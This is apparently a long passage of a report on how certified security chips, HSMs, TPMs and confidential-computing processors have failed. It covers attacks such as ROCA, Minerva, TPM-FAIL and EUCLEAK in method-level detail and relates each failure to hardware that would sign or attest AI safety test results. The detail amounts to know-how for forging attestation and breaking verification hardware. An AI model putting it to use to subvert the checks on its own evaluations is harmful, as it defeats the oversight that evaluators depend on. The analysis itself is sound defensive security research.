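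An HSM can also fail because of a bug in the software beneath its commands. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a buffer overflow, an error that lets incoming data overwrite memory reserved for something else, in Gemalto's SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2 HSM. They found it by sending many malformed inputs to an emulator, a software imitation of the HSM that came with its development kit, and then confirmed it on a real device. The flaw let them permanently install their own firmware, which could read out all the secrets. Because the emulator let them search for the flaw without risking any hardware, points for samples would have added little to this attack's score.

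An evaluator who relied on this HSM to sign AI test results would have had little warning that it was compromised. Once the attacker's firmware is installed, the device no longer matches any target of evaluation, but its casing and seals are intact. *Tamper Resistance* does not say which certificate the HSM held or whether it covered the faulty firmware. It does report the criticism that the FIPS 140 standards of the time did not cover buffer overflows or attacks through the command interface, so a FIPS certificate that included the firmware could still have missed the flaw.

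### Sorting the failures

The 4758 is the clearest case of a component that the certificate did not cover. A careful buyer could have found the gap before any attack by comparing the certified software with the software the bank ran.

The terminals are harder to classify. The requirement covered the data line, so the laboratories either never tried an attack through it or considered one and wrongly judged the line safe. APACS said only that the Common Criteria reports identified no specific vulnerabilities "that required additional mitigation", which is consistent with both explanations, and outsiders cannot tell which is right while the reports are secret. If the laboratories overlooked the attack, a longer list of tests would help, but if they misjudged it, somebody else has to check their judgement.

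The 2019 HSM could belong in any of the groups, depending on what its certificate covered and what the laboratory tried.

Drimer and colleagues propose a way to find such gaps in advance. Designers list everything that needs protection, trace where each item travels, and state at every boundary which component protects it. For an AI safety check, the list would include the test score as well as the keys, and the trace would run from the AI accelerator through the connecting wires and software to the HSM that signs the score.

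Murdoch and colleagues cite a much earlier warning about such gaps, in a 1970 report for the US Department of Defense. Willis Ware, who chaired the group behind the report, warned against adding uncertified parts to a certified system. The group wanted the design certified and each installation certified separately, including the equipment in place, its communication links and the organisation that runs it. FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certify only the design.

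## How were certified security chips defeated?

The paperclip attack on payment terminals did not extract the terminals' own keys, but other researchers have extracted keys from certified security chips. One cut into the circuit. Most of the others didn't have to, because they could exploit a weakness in how the chip generated its keys or in how long it took to use them.

### Cutting into the circuit

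At the Black Hat conference in February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, who had worked on pay-TV security, described how he had read secrets from an Infineon SLE 66 chip. Computer makers used the chip as a trusted platform module (TPM), and BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, had certified chips of this family at EAL5+. Tarnovsky dissolved the packaging with acid, removed the protective mesh and placed a fine needle on the wires that carried data inside the chip. The work took about six months.

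Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, that independent tests had found the attack required great skill, and that the attacker would gain the secrets of only one computer. This was a fair answer, because Tarnovsky would still have had to open and probe a second chip to attack it, though practice would have made the work quicker.

### Random numbers that repeated

Taiwan's government issues smartcards that citizens use to file tax returns and sign documents online. In *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*, Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013) collected 3,002,000 of the cards' digital certificates from a public directory. The certificates contained about 2.3 million distinct RSA keys of 1,024 bits and 700,000 of 2,048 bits.

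An RSA public key is the product of two large prime numbers that the chip chooses at random and keeps secret. Anyone who finds one of the primes can work out the private key. If two chips choose the same prime, a quick calculation on their public keys finds it, just as it would find 7 as the common factor of 77 and 91. Using only a computer and the public directory, the team broke 103 keys in this way, then studied the repeated primes, worked out how the random numbers had gone wrong, and broke 81 more.

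All 184 weak keys came from the Renesas HD65145C1 chip. BSI had certified it at EAL4+ after tests by the laboratory T-Systems, according to the team's website, *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. The finished card was advertised as having passed FIPS 140-2 at level 2. On the affected cards, the random-number generator often got stuck repeating a short pattern, such as 001001001. Bernstein and colleagues found 46 keys divisible by the first prime above 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, the prime a search would reach if the generator produced only zeros.

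The 184 keys were about one in 12,500 of the shorter keys, so a laboratory that tested a few dozen chips would probably have seen only working ones. The cards could have caught the fault by checking the generator's output before making a key. The Taiwanese authority that issues the digital certificates confirmed which chip was responsible. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no problem with the 2,048-bit cards but urged the manufacturer to publish the generator's design and give researchers copies to test.

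### ROCA: a flaw in the mathematics of the keys

Only some of the units in Taiwan were faulty, but ROCA was a flaw in a software library that Infineon supplied with its chips, so it affected every RSA key of a vulnerable length that the library generated. Nemec, Sys and colleagues found it in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria EAL5+ (*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, 2017).

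To find a prime, a chip normally picks a large random number, tests it, and tries again if the test fails. Most candidates fail because they have a small factor such as 3 or 7, and each test is slow on a small chip. Infineon's "fast prime" method saved time by giving every prime the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. For a 2,048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes, and the chip chooses k and a at random. A number of this form can't be divisible by any of those 126 primes, so far fewer candidates fail.

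This method makes the primes less random. Each prime in a 2,048-bit key is 1,024 bits long, but M takes up about 971 of them, which leaves 53 bits for k. The second term adds only about 255 bits of randomness, because the remainders start repeating after about 2²⁵⁵ values. Each prime therefore has about 308 bits of randomness, compared with more than 1,000 for an ordinary one.

Nobody could try 2³⁰⁸ possibilities, but the mathematician Don Coppersmith had shown in 1996 how to calculate a whole prime from partial knowledge of it, and the fixed structure provides much of that knowledge. Nemec and colleagues reduced the remaining guesswork enough that a single processor core could break a 1,024-bit key in at most 3 months and a 2,048-bit key in at most 100 years, and in half that time on average. The work is easy to split among machines, so a thousand cores would break the longer key in about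 five weeks at most.

The attacker needs only the public key and no access to the device, so neither tamper evidence nor tamper response helps. If such a chip had signed the results of AI safety tests, anyone able to check the signatures could also have worked out how to forge them.

An evaluation could easily miss this flaw. The numbers were prime, the keys worked, and the random-number generator was sound. Randomness was lost afterwards, when the library turned the generator's output into primes. Tests for side channels and fault injection check whether secrets can be extracted from the chip, and the chip wasn't leaking any. To catch the flaw, an evaluator would have had to analyze the formula as a problem in number theory. Infineon said that BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during the certification. Outside mathematicians couldn't examine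 the method because Infineon had not published it. The Czech researchers first noticed something odd when they compared very large numbers of keys from different smartcards and libraries.

An estimated tens of millions of devices or more were affected. The structure that makes the keys weak also gives each one a recognisable fingerprint, which an ordinary laptop can check in microseconds, so owners could find out whether they had a weak key. The article *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia, whose national identity cards used the Infineon chips, blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and replaced their digital certificates.

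### Minerva and TPM-FAIL: signatures that took too long

ECDSA, another common signature method, has a different weak point. For each signature the chip picks a new secret number, k, called a nonce. (The nonce in an attestation report, by contrast, is not secret.) The signature contains two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × d) / k

Here h is the hash of the message and d is the private key, and the chip does the arithmetic modulo a fixed public number. Everything except k and d is public, so anyone who learns k for one signature can calculate the private key. A few bits of k from each of many signatures can also be enough.

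*Minerva* (Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2020) describes a leak of this kind in the Atmel AT90SC, a smartcard chip with a FIPS 140-2 certificate. The chip finished signing slightly sooner when k began with zeros. The team, which first disclosed the problem in 2019, recovered the private key by timing about 2,100 signatures. They also found the same mistake in five software libraries.

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2020), also disclosed in 2019, describes attacks on two TPMs, one from STMicroelectronics with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ and one that Intel implemented in firmware. The researchers used software on the computer that contained the TPM, and recovered the STMicroelectronics chip's key after fewer than 40,000 signatures and the Intel TPM's key after about 1,300. They also recovered a key from an Intel-based server over a network in about five hours. STMicroelectronics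 produced a corrected version, which the researchers tested and could not break.

Minerva then applied better mathematics to the TPM-FAIL measurements and needed only 900 signatures instead of 40,000. If a laboratory had dismissed the leak because exploiting it took 40,000 signatures, its judgement would soon have been out of date.

### The Titan key

Google's Titan Security Key is a small device that signs a challenge to prove who is logging in to an account. Google advertised the chip inside it, an NXP A700X, as designed to resist physical attempts to extract its keys. In *A Side Journey to Titan*, Lomne and Roche (2021) of the French security company NinjaLab extracted a key from the chip.

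The Titan key is difficult to study because its owner can't see or choose the private key. The researchers therefore bought an NXP smartcard that used the same cryptographic library but accepted their own programs and keys. They learned to read part of each nonce from the card's electromagnetic emissions, and used 4,000 signatures to recover a key they already knew. The same method worked on the Titan key with 6,000 signatures. Under the EU's scoring rules, needing the smartcard would add nothing to the chip's resistance score, because anyone could buy one.

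An attacker would need the device for about ten hours. Roche estimates that the equipment costs about 12,000 euros and notes that a related NXP card received an EAL5+ certificate in 2015. NinjaLab lists all versions of the Titan key as affected, along with an older YubiKey, four Feitian products and seven types of NXP smartcard. NXP's two newer chip families, which have more recent Common Criteria certificates, were not affected as far as the company knew.

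Google said the attack did not materially weaken the key's protection against remote attackers, according to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*. SecurityWeek reported that Google also declined to pay a reward because the flaw was in NXP's product. Lomne and Roche agree that using the Titan key is safer than using no security key. The key's main purpose is to stop phishing, and to clone it, a thief would have to take it, open its glued casing with hot air and a scalpel, and return it before the owner noticed.

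### EUCLEAK: a flaw in the timing of one operation

In 2021 NinjaLab noted that newer YubiKeys contained an Infineon chip and were safe from the Titan attack. Three years later Roche found a different leak in that chip's cryptographic library. NinjaLab says the flaw went unnoticed for about 14 years and through some 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, the two highest levels.

The leak comes from dividing by k, the last major step in an ECDSA signature. Infineon's library used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by another, then divides the second number by the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. This takes two divisions for 40 and 13, but five for 40 and 23, with quotients 1, 1, 2, 1 and 5. Those quotients are enough to recover 40 and 23. If the time each division takes depends on its quotient, someone who times them all can learn a great deal about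 the input.

As a defence, Infineon's chip first multiplied k by a random number, the mask, so that Euclid's algorithm worked on a disguised value. But Roche explains in *EUCLEAK* that the mask was only 32 bits long. An attacker can work out the disguised value from the timing, then use a computer to try all 4.3 billion possible masks until one produces the right private key. A mask as long as k would have made this search hopeless, and an algorithm that always took the same time would have removed the leak.

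Many evaluations missed the flaw even though the laboratories had a big advantage over Roche, because evaluations at these levels normally include the source code. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the misses. One likely reason is that the division is a short operation at the end of the signature, while most published attacks on ECDSA had targeted the much longer calculation before it. The mask may also have made the division look protected. And each evaluation of a library can build on the results of the last, so 80 passes are much weaker evidence of security than 80 independent searches would be.

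The measurements take a few minutes once the device is open, and Roche's computation took about a day. The equipment cost about $11,000. The vulnerability record in GCVE (2024) lists YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7.0 and the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module (HSM), with firmware older than 2.4.0. Nobody has published a count of all the products that contain the library.

*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a partial repeat of the attack by a team at the security company NCC Group. The team built its own probe from a short length of cable and captured the revealing signal within two weeks, but ran out of time before recovering a key. The original project to find the leak had taken two years.

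BSI issued new certificates for three Infineon TPMs with corrected software, and heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI was still analysing other products. BSI said German identity cards were safe because they did not combine the Infineon chips with the faulty library. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* explains that older YubiKeys kept the flaw because their hardware blocks firmware updates, a restriction that normally protects them from tampering. Yubico considered the risk low and offered to look at replacements case by case. Infineon continues to earn top ratings for newer products, including an AVA_VAN.5 certificate from BSI (2026) for another family of security chips.

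### Did the chips still deserve their ratings?

Yubico and other manufacturers stress that EUCLEAK requires possession of the device, special equipment and expertise. Partly for these reasons, Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 4.9 out of 10 for its own security key. This is reasonable reassurance for someone who uses a key to log in to email, but it doesn't settle whether the chip still meets its certified level, because AVA_VAN.5 already assumes an attacker with the chip in hand, expert skills and expensive machines.

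The EU's current table for chips allows a rough estimate of the score for EUCLEAK:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months: 6 | Up to a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert or multiple experts: 5–7 | Proficient or expert: 2–4 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | Public: 0 | – |
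| Total | 14–16 | 9–11 |

The sum is between 23 and 27, and a chip needs 31 for AVA_VAN.5. The Titan attack scores about the same, since ten hours also counts as "up to a day". Even if each repeat of EUCLEAK took up to a month, the highest total would be 30. If a laboratory classed the instruments as standard, which NCC Group's homemade probe makes plausible, the original range would fall to between 19 and 23. The estimate leaves out the points for a chip's packaging, which are worth at most 6 and would lift only the top of the range past 31.

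So the manufacturers' argument probably fails at AVA_VAN.5, although a chip certified at a lower level could still pass. BSI's response also suggests this, since heise online reports that some affected products met the security criteria only after software updates. The argument fits Tarnovsky's attack better, because anyone repeating it would have needed scarce skills and costly tools for each chip.

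### A certified eSIM in 2025

In July 2025 the Polish company Security Explorations reported that it had broken the security of an eSIM from Kigen. An eSIM is a security chip that stores mobile phone subscriptions, and this one ran Kigen's software on a certified Infineon chip. The software did not properly check the small programs that users could install, so a malicious program could read the memory of other programs. The researchers extracted the private key that proves the eSIM is genuine and used it to download several phone networks' subscription data in readable form.

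Kigen replied that the attacker needed both physical access to the eSIM and publicly known test keys, and issued a fix. Security Explorations thought an attack over the air might also be possible. The phone networks accepted any device that presented a valid key and could not detect that the key had been extracted from the chip.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Certificate | Flaw | What the attacker needed | Devices affected | What followed |
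|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky, 2010 | Infineon SLE 66 family, EAL5+ | Internal wires readable after removal of the mesh | The chip, six months, acid and microscopic probing tools | One chip per attack | Infineon called the risk manageable |
| Taiwan's citizen cards, 2013 | Renesas chip, EAL4+; card advertised as FIPS 140-2 level 2 | Random-number generator stuck on some cards | The public keys and a computer | 184 keys found | The issuing authority confirmed the source |
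| ROCA, 2017 | Infineon library in products with EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 | Primes with too little randomness | One public key, and up to 100 years of single-core computing for 2,048 bits | At least tens of millions | Estonia blocked cards and replaced their digital certificates |
| Minerva, 2019 | Atmel AT90SC, FIPS 140-2 | Signing time revealed the length of the nonce | About 2,100 timed signatures | The chip and five software libraries | Most of the libraries issued corrections |
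| TPM-FAIL, 2019 | STMicroelectronics TPM, EAL4+ | Signing time revealed part of the nonce | Under 40,000 timed signatures, later 900 | The TPM, and Intel's firmware version | Corrected versions |
| Titan key, 2021 | Related NXP card, EAL5+ | Electromagnetic leak of part of the nonce | About ten hours with the device and 12,000 euros of equipment | All Titan keys of the time and a dozen other product types | Newer NXP families not known to be affected |
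| EUCLEAK, 2024 | Infineon library, about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | Division by the nonce took a variable time | Minutes with the opened device, a day of computing and 11,000 dollars of equipment | No published total | New certificates for three corrected TPMs; old YubiKeys cannot be updated |
| Kigen eSIM, 2025 | Certified Infineon chip | Software did not properly check installed programs | The eSIM and publicly known test keys | No published total | Kigen issued a correction |

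## Do certificates predict which devices resist attack, and for how long?

Researchers rarely publish papers about chips they failed to break, so a list of famous breaks cannot show how often certified devices fail. Measuring that requires taking all the certified products and counting the ones with known flaws. A group at Masaryk University, whose members also worked on ROCA and Minerva, has done this for Common Criteria in its sec-certs project.

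### Matching certificates to known flaws

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. They looked for the same products in the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the product versions each one affects. The two sources share no product numbers, so their software had to compare names. It accepted a match if the vendor was identical, the main version numbers agreed and the product names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found the software right in 89% of cases.

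The software found known flaws in 362 products, about 7% of the total. That is probably a minimum, because the software could match only 684 products to any entry in the database. Of those 684, 53% had known flaws, but that figure overestimates the share among certified products in general, because a product often enters the database only when somebody reports a flaw in it. About 59% of the flaws became public after the product received its certificate. The most common types, such as buffer overflows and failures to check input, were much the same as in open-source software.

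The team also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value means higher levels go with fewer or milder flaws, and zero means no relationship.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
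| Vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Configuration management (how the vendor controls versions) | −0.08 | −0.35 |

Products with higher levels therefore had about as many known flaws as the others, but the flaws tended to be milder. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, which seems generous, since a correlation of −0.34 means the AVA_VAN level accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the severity rankings. It is also unclear whether the testing made the flaws milder. Configuration management, which is mostly good record-keeping, correlates with milder flaws as closely as vulnerability assessment does. Careful vendors may do well at both and also make products with milder flaws.

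A bigger limitation for tamper-resistant hardware is that the study's correlations leave out smartcards and similar chips. They therefore can't show whether a chip with AVA_VAN.5 is less likely to fail than one with AVA_VAN.4. The team had found only two distinct flaws in these chips, ROCA and the flaw in the Titan key, affecting 23 certificates. They explain that the smartcard industry does not use the database as its main way of reporting flaws. But smartcards make up 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same project.

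The project had no equivalent result for FIPS 140 in 2024. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) listed matching FIPS modules to known flaws as future work. In one example, the database entry for TPM-FAIL and a FIPS certificate name the same STMicroelectronics chip, but the firmware differs, so the shared name does not show that the certified version had the flaw.

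### How one flaw spreads

A vendor that builds on a certified chip can reuse the chip's evaluation, so many certificates depend on a few components. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues mapped these links by searching each product's certification documents for the certificate numbers of other products. About 62% of smartcard certificates relied on at least one other certified product. The most widely used component was an Infineon chip with the library that caused the ROCA vulnerability. 77 other certified products referred to it directly or through another product.

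To estimate how widely a serious flaw would spread, the team took 15 groups of linked products, found the most widely used component in each, nearly always a chip, and read the references to it by hand. On average, a flaw in that component could affect 70% of the products in the group. The true figure could be lower, because a product may contain a chip without using the faulty function. The team left out the largest group, which had 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand.

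Matyas and Svenda (2026) report in *sec-certs* that the ten most widely used products are in 16% of active smartcards, down from 23% in November 2023. These components tend to have higher assurance levels than other products, so laboratories at least examine them more thoroughly. Janovsky and colleagues think sharing components improves security overall, because specialists evaluate each component separately and the references help users trace a flaw.

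Tracing a flaw can still be difficult. In June 2017, four months before ROCA became public, an Austrian health-service provider sent EU governments a memo about it. The memo named two affected products from a company that had built on Infineon's chips, but not Infineon itself. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. Janovsky and colleagues report that the Estonian government did not learn until September that its cards were affected. A list of certified chips would not have been enough to make the connection, because the cards and the products in the memo shared only the software library. Anyone relying on AI hardware would need a list of both the chips and the library versions inside it.

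### What the public record leaves out

*Lessons learned from blackbox analyses of software and hardware cryptographic implementations* (Švenda, 2025) lists 26 flaws and attacks published since 1996 on smartcards, trusted platform modules (TPMs) and similar devices. Academics working without vendors or evaluation laboratories found 16, independent security companies found five, and vendors found three. Evaluation laboratories helped find the other two.

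This is odd, because vendors and laboratories can see the design while most outsiders cannot. Švenda's explanation is that academics want publications and security companies want publicity, whereas vendors and laboratories probably keep many of their findings to themselves. Some of those findings would be flaws the vendor fixed before selling the product, which is how certification should work. Others may affect devices that people still use.

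Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks on a widely used certified chip than on an obscure uncertified one, so the certified chip can look worse merely because more people have studied it. On the other hand, Švenda notes that outsiders can usually obtain only cards that are one or two generations old. A state that breaks a current chip has good reason to keep quiet, and can spend years on the work. Public records are therefore least informative about state attackers, who are the main concern when governments use hardware to check each other's AI systems.

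Many devices are never publicly tested. In 2023 the security company Quarkslab reported two flaws in the reference code that TPM makers share. It could not tell how the flaws affected TPMs on separate chips, because the firmware updates it tried to examine were encrypted. Quarkslab's *Two major vulnerabilities found in the TPM2.0* warns that these chips may still be affected.

Researchers can avoid some of these biases by testing a whole class of devices, whether or not they expect to find anything. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) did this for TPMs, and the project has covered more than 80 firmware versions from six vendors. One Intel TPM had a flaw that revealed a private key after nine signatures. The flaw received no entry in the vulnerability database because the product counted as outdated, so a study based on the database would miss it. The paper also found that vendors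 had fixed earlier flaws inconsistently and had not made clear which versions were affected.

The same group has tested more than 25 hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency. They collected 100,000 signatures and random values and found no bias or timing leaks. Some of the wallets had gone through private audits but had neither a Common Criteria nor a FIPS certificate. Švenda attributes the lack of flaws to the wallets' narrow range of functions and their good open-source code, which other vendors can copy and correct. The timing measurements were coarse and the project did not attempt more demanding physical attacks, so a wallet could pass these tests and still leak its key to a probe. But simple, open designs seem to have worked at least as well as certification against the kind of mistake behind Minerva and TPM-FAIL.

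### Who pays the laboratory

Certification is supposed to help buyers who know less about a product than its seller does. *Certification and Evaluation* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) argues that it often fails because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Vendors can look for the most lenient laboratory, so stricter ones lose business unless they relax their standards. Governments license the laboratories to prevent this, but Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, however many flaws later turned up in products it had passed.

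They give an example from the late 1990s, when European governments were negotiating rules for digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The British and German governments thought the French proposals were insecure. France wrote a protection profile that suited its own industry and got an English laboratory to evaluate it. The British government could then either accept the result or undermine confidence in its own licensing system, and it accepted.

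A second argument is that careless vendors have the most to gain from buying a certificate if it costs less than fixing the product. Ben Edelman found signs of this in 2006 among websites that displayed a privacy seal called TRUSTe. Moore reports in *Economics* that 5.4% of sites with the seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5% of all sites. This is weak evidence about security chips, since a Common Criteria evaluation usually costs hundreds of thousands of euros and includes laboratory tests. The sec-certs correlations also point slightly in the opposite direction.

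The argument about payment is harder to dismiss, because even Janovsky and colleagues, whose figures are fairly favourable to certification, think that laboratories have a conflict of interest. Švenda describes laboratories as caught between analysing a product rigorously and keeping its vendor as a customer.

Certifiers respond that laboratories do not make the final decision. In the FIPS programme, NIST reviews the work of accredited laboratories. Under the EUCC, bodies that issue "high" certificates undergo peer assessment every five years. For chips, the JHAS group keeps a shared list of attacks, so a laboratory can't easily overlook a known one.

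Certifiers can also point to flaws that vendors corrected because of the tests. In 2002 the head of the FIPS programme said that 80 of 164 modules submitted had flaws in physical security, random-number generation or key management, according to LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT*. NIST (2011) reported that 61% of modules had security flaws, which vendors corrected during testing. It concluded that without the programme the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly built cryptography. That conclusion assumes the vendors would not have found the flaws themselves. The laboratories clearly caught many ordinary mistakes, but the figures don't show how many they missed.

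Anderson and Fuloria were more hopeful about industrial control systems, because the companies that buy them also suffer if the systems fail. In AI safety checks, the AI developer would normally buy the hardware, but an outside evaluator would suffer much of the harm from a false result. The evaluator could improve the incentives by choosing the laboratory and paying for the tests.

### How a certificate ages

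A Common Criteria certificate is normally valid for five years. SOG-IS, the European agreement that preceded the EUCC, explains that this period is an administrative compromise between the needs of certification bodies and businesses. It is not an estimate of how long the product will resist attack. The EUCC also sets a maximum of five years, which a national authority can extend, according to Applus+ Laboratories' *EUCC*.

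A device may stay in use after its certificate expires. Eurosmart (2022) notes that identity documents are usually valid for ten years, so their makers have to renew the certificates several times. Renewal requires re-examining the product, but it does not make the chips already in use more resistant to attack.

Attack techniques improve during those five years, so some schemes require earlier re-assessment. The German and Dutch schemes tell vendors to have the oldest certificate in a composite product re-evaluated every 18 months. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky and colleagues checked how old component certificates were when new smartcard certificates cited them. The component certificates were over the limit in 1% of Dutch cases, 19% of French cases and 23% of German cases, although the French figure fell to 4% for certificates issued from 2020. Some re-assessments may have taken place without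 appearing in public documents.

The team also found 14 products whose new certificates relied on component certificates that had already been archived. The June 2023 certificate for one version of the KoCoBox MED+, a network connector, cited a smartcard certificate archived almost three years earlier.

According to YesWeHack's *EUCC cyber certification scheme enters early adopter phase*, when someone reports a flaw in a product with an EUCC certificate, the vendor must analyse whether the product still meets its requirements and promptly fix a confirmed flaw. Vendors with older Common Criteria certificates have not always fixed flaws promptly. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates (documents that cover minor changes to a certified product) for products with newly reported flaws. In one case, the vendor left the vulnerable feature in place and told users to keep it switched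 off. In another, the vendor fixed three flaws three years after certification, although they had been public before the product was certified. Several updates stated that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation, with the reasons in a confidential report.

Outsiders often can't tell why a certificate ended. The team found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of them covered products with a publicly known flaw. The others may have ended for harmless reasons, or because of flaws that nobody announced.

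A patched version is uncertified until the certification body accepts the change, so in the meantime the owner has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. NIST (2026) acknowledges that FIPS validation has had difficulty keeping up with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. The cost of recertification also discourages voluntary improvements. Švenda expects vendors to fix obvious bugs but to leave out stronger protections unless required to add them.

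In an AI safety check, the two sides would need to agree in advance whether the evaluator will accept an urgent patch before it is certified, and for how long. Otherwise the developer could use a patch as an excuse to run unexamined firmware, or the evaluator could have to rely on hardware with a publicly known weakness.

### Does AI assistance make skill cheaper?

The scoring rules for chips award up to 13 points for expertise over the two phases, on the assumption that experts are scarce. AI systems that can do some of an expert's work would weaken that assumption.

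It is fairly clear that AI can help find software flaws. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) cites studies that used language models for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system) and protocol fuzzing (sending a program malformed messages to find flaws). Researchers found the 2019 flaw in Gemalto's hardware security module (HSM) in a similar way, and an AI agent could run such a search on thousands of emulators at once.

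There is much less evidence on physical attacks. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, claims that AI agents reduce the knowledge and cost needed for side-channel attacks. Its example is AgentSCA, which Yaman proposed in 2023. In AgentSCA, a language model reads a description of the hardware, writes a script to probe it, and improves the script using statistics from each test. Someone still has to open the device and position the probe. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, which develops AI agents for the same purpose, says that the use of language models to discover side channels has not yet been systematically studied. There seem to be no public measurements of how much skill or time an AI assistant saves in a physical attack on a certified chip.

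The scoring table can at least show how much such savings would matter. The AES attack in Thiebeauld's example scored 26 points, enough for the chip to qualify for AVA_VAN.4. If an assistant allowed a proficient person to do the expert's part, the score would fall to 23, enough only for AVA_VAN.3. If it also cut the first phase from a month to a week and allowed a layman to repeat the attack, the score would fall to 20, enough only for AVA_VAN.2. Of those 20 points, 13 come from secret design documents and equipment, which an assistant doesn't supply.

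Laboratories can use the same assistants and might then find more flaws in their three person-months. But a chip that passed before the assistants existed would keep its old rating until a laboratory tested it again.

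## How secure are the processors that could run AI checks today?

An evaluator who wants a signed test result has to rely on server processors and GPUs with trusted execution environments (TEEs). Since autumn 2025, researchers have forged attestation on processors from Intel and AMD. Their equipment cost at most about $1,000, and one attack on AMD needed only software.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

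A cloud company usually divides a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. A program called the hypervisor manages them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP turn a whole virtual machine into a TEE, called a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor should be unable to read or change it. On AMD processors, a small built-in security processor sets up this protection and signs the attestation reports. TDX's reports rely on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, known as enclaves.

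Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area to GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 used in the Gemini pilot, and the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia says Blackwell systems can protect up to eight GPUs together by encrypting the links between them. In Nvidia's own benchmark, an open model with 397 billion parameters produced 1.0% to 7.5% less text per second with the protection on. Speed is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to checking a large model this way.

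### From the fused key to the model's key

The owner of a model can keep its weights encrypted until a machine has proved what it is running. On a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, the proof works roughly as follows:

1. In the factory, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU, and Intel fuses a secret root key into each processor. Intel keeps a copy of the root key, from which it works out the processor's "certification key" and issues a certificate for it.
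2. On the running server, an Intel enclave uses the certification key to vouch for an attestation key, which signs the report on the confidential virtual machine.
3. The GPU signs a report on its own hardware. Nvidia's attestation service compares both reports with a list of approved values.
4. If everything matches, the model's owner sends the decryption key into the confidential virtual machine.

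*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server with several processors generates shared root keys on site, so Intel has to register the server before issuing certificates. On AMD, the security processor normally signs the attestation report with a key derived from the chip.

The decryption key ends up in memory that the Intel or AMD processor protects, so a thief could get it without breaking into a GPU. NVIDIA also says attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, so it wouldn't detect later changes to the virtual machine.

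### What the makers exclude

In a paper Intel first published in 2021, Johnson and colleagues at the company tabulate what SGX on servers protects against. SGX protects memory from malicious software in every respect they consider. It does not stop someone with access to the hardware from changing memory or replaying old contents. It keeps the contents confidential from such an attacker only if they see the encrypted data once, and not while the system is changing it.

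AMD similarly puts physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, citing a technical paper in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). But SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an owner who controls the software. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde explain in *FABRICKED* (2026) that the customer has to trust only the hardware, its microcode, the security processor's firmware and the customer's own virtual machine. The hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware may both be malicious.

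NVIDIA's description of Blackwell lists no exclusions. But Blackwell's attestation includes a report from the Intel or AMD processor, so that processor's exclusions also apply to the combined system.

Neither NVIDIA's description nor Intel's and AMD's replies to the attacks described below mention a certificate. Individual components may have certificates, but an evaluator would need to check what they cover. A FIPS 140 certificate for a cryptographic module inside the processor would not cover the memory modules outside it. Under Common Criteria, a laboratory could award AVA_VAN.5 without testing the memory if the security target copied the makers' exclusions.

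### Why the processor can't tell old memory from new

Encryption hides what is in memory. Integrity protection detects changes to it, and freshness ensures that the processor is reading the latest version. Without freshness, an attacker who can't read a block of memory can still save the encrypted version and put it back later. The old block decrypts correctly because the processor wrote it.

The first versions of SGX, on ordinary PCs, provided freshness with a tree of counters. The lowest counters tracked changes to memory, and higher ones protected the counters below them. The processor kept the top level on the chip, out of an attacker's reach. If someone restored an old block of memory, its counter no longer matched.

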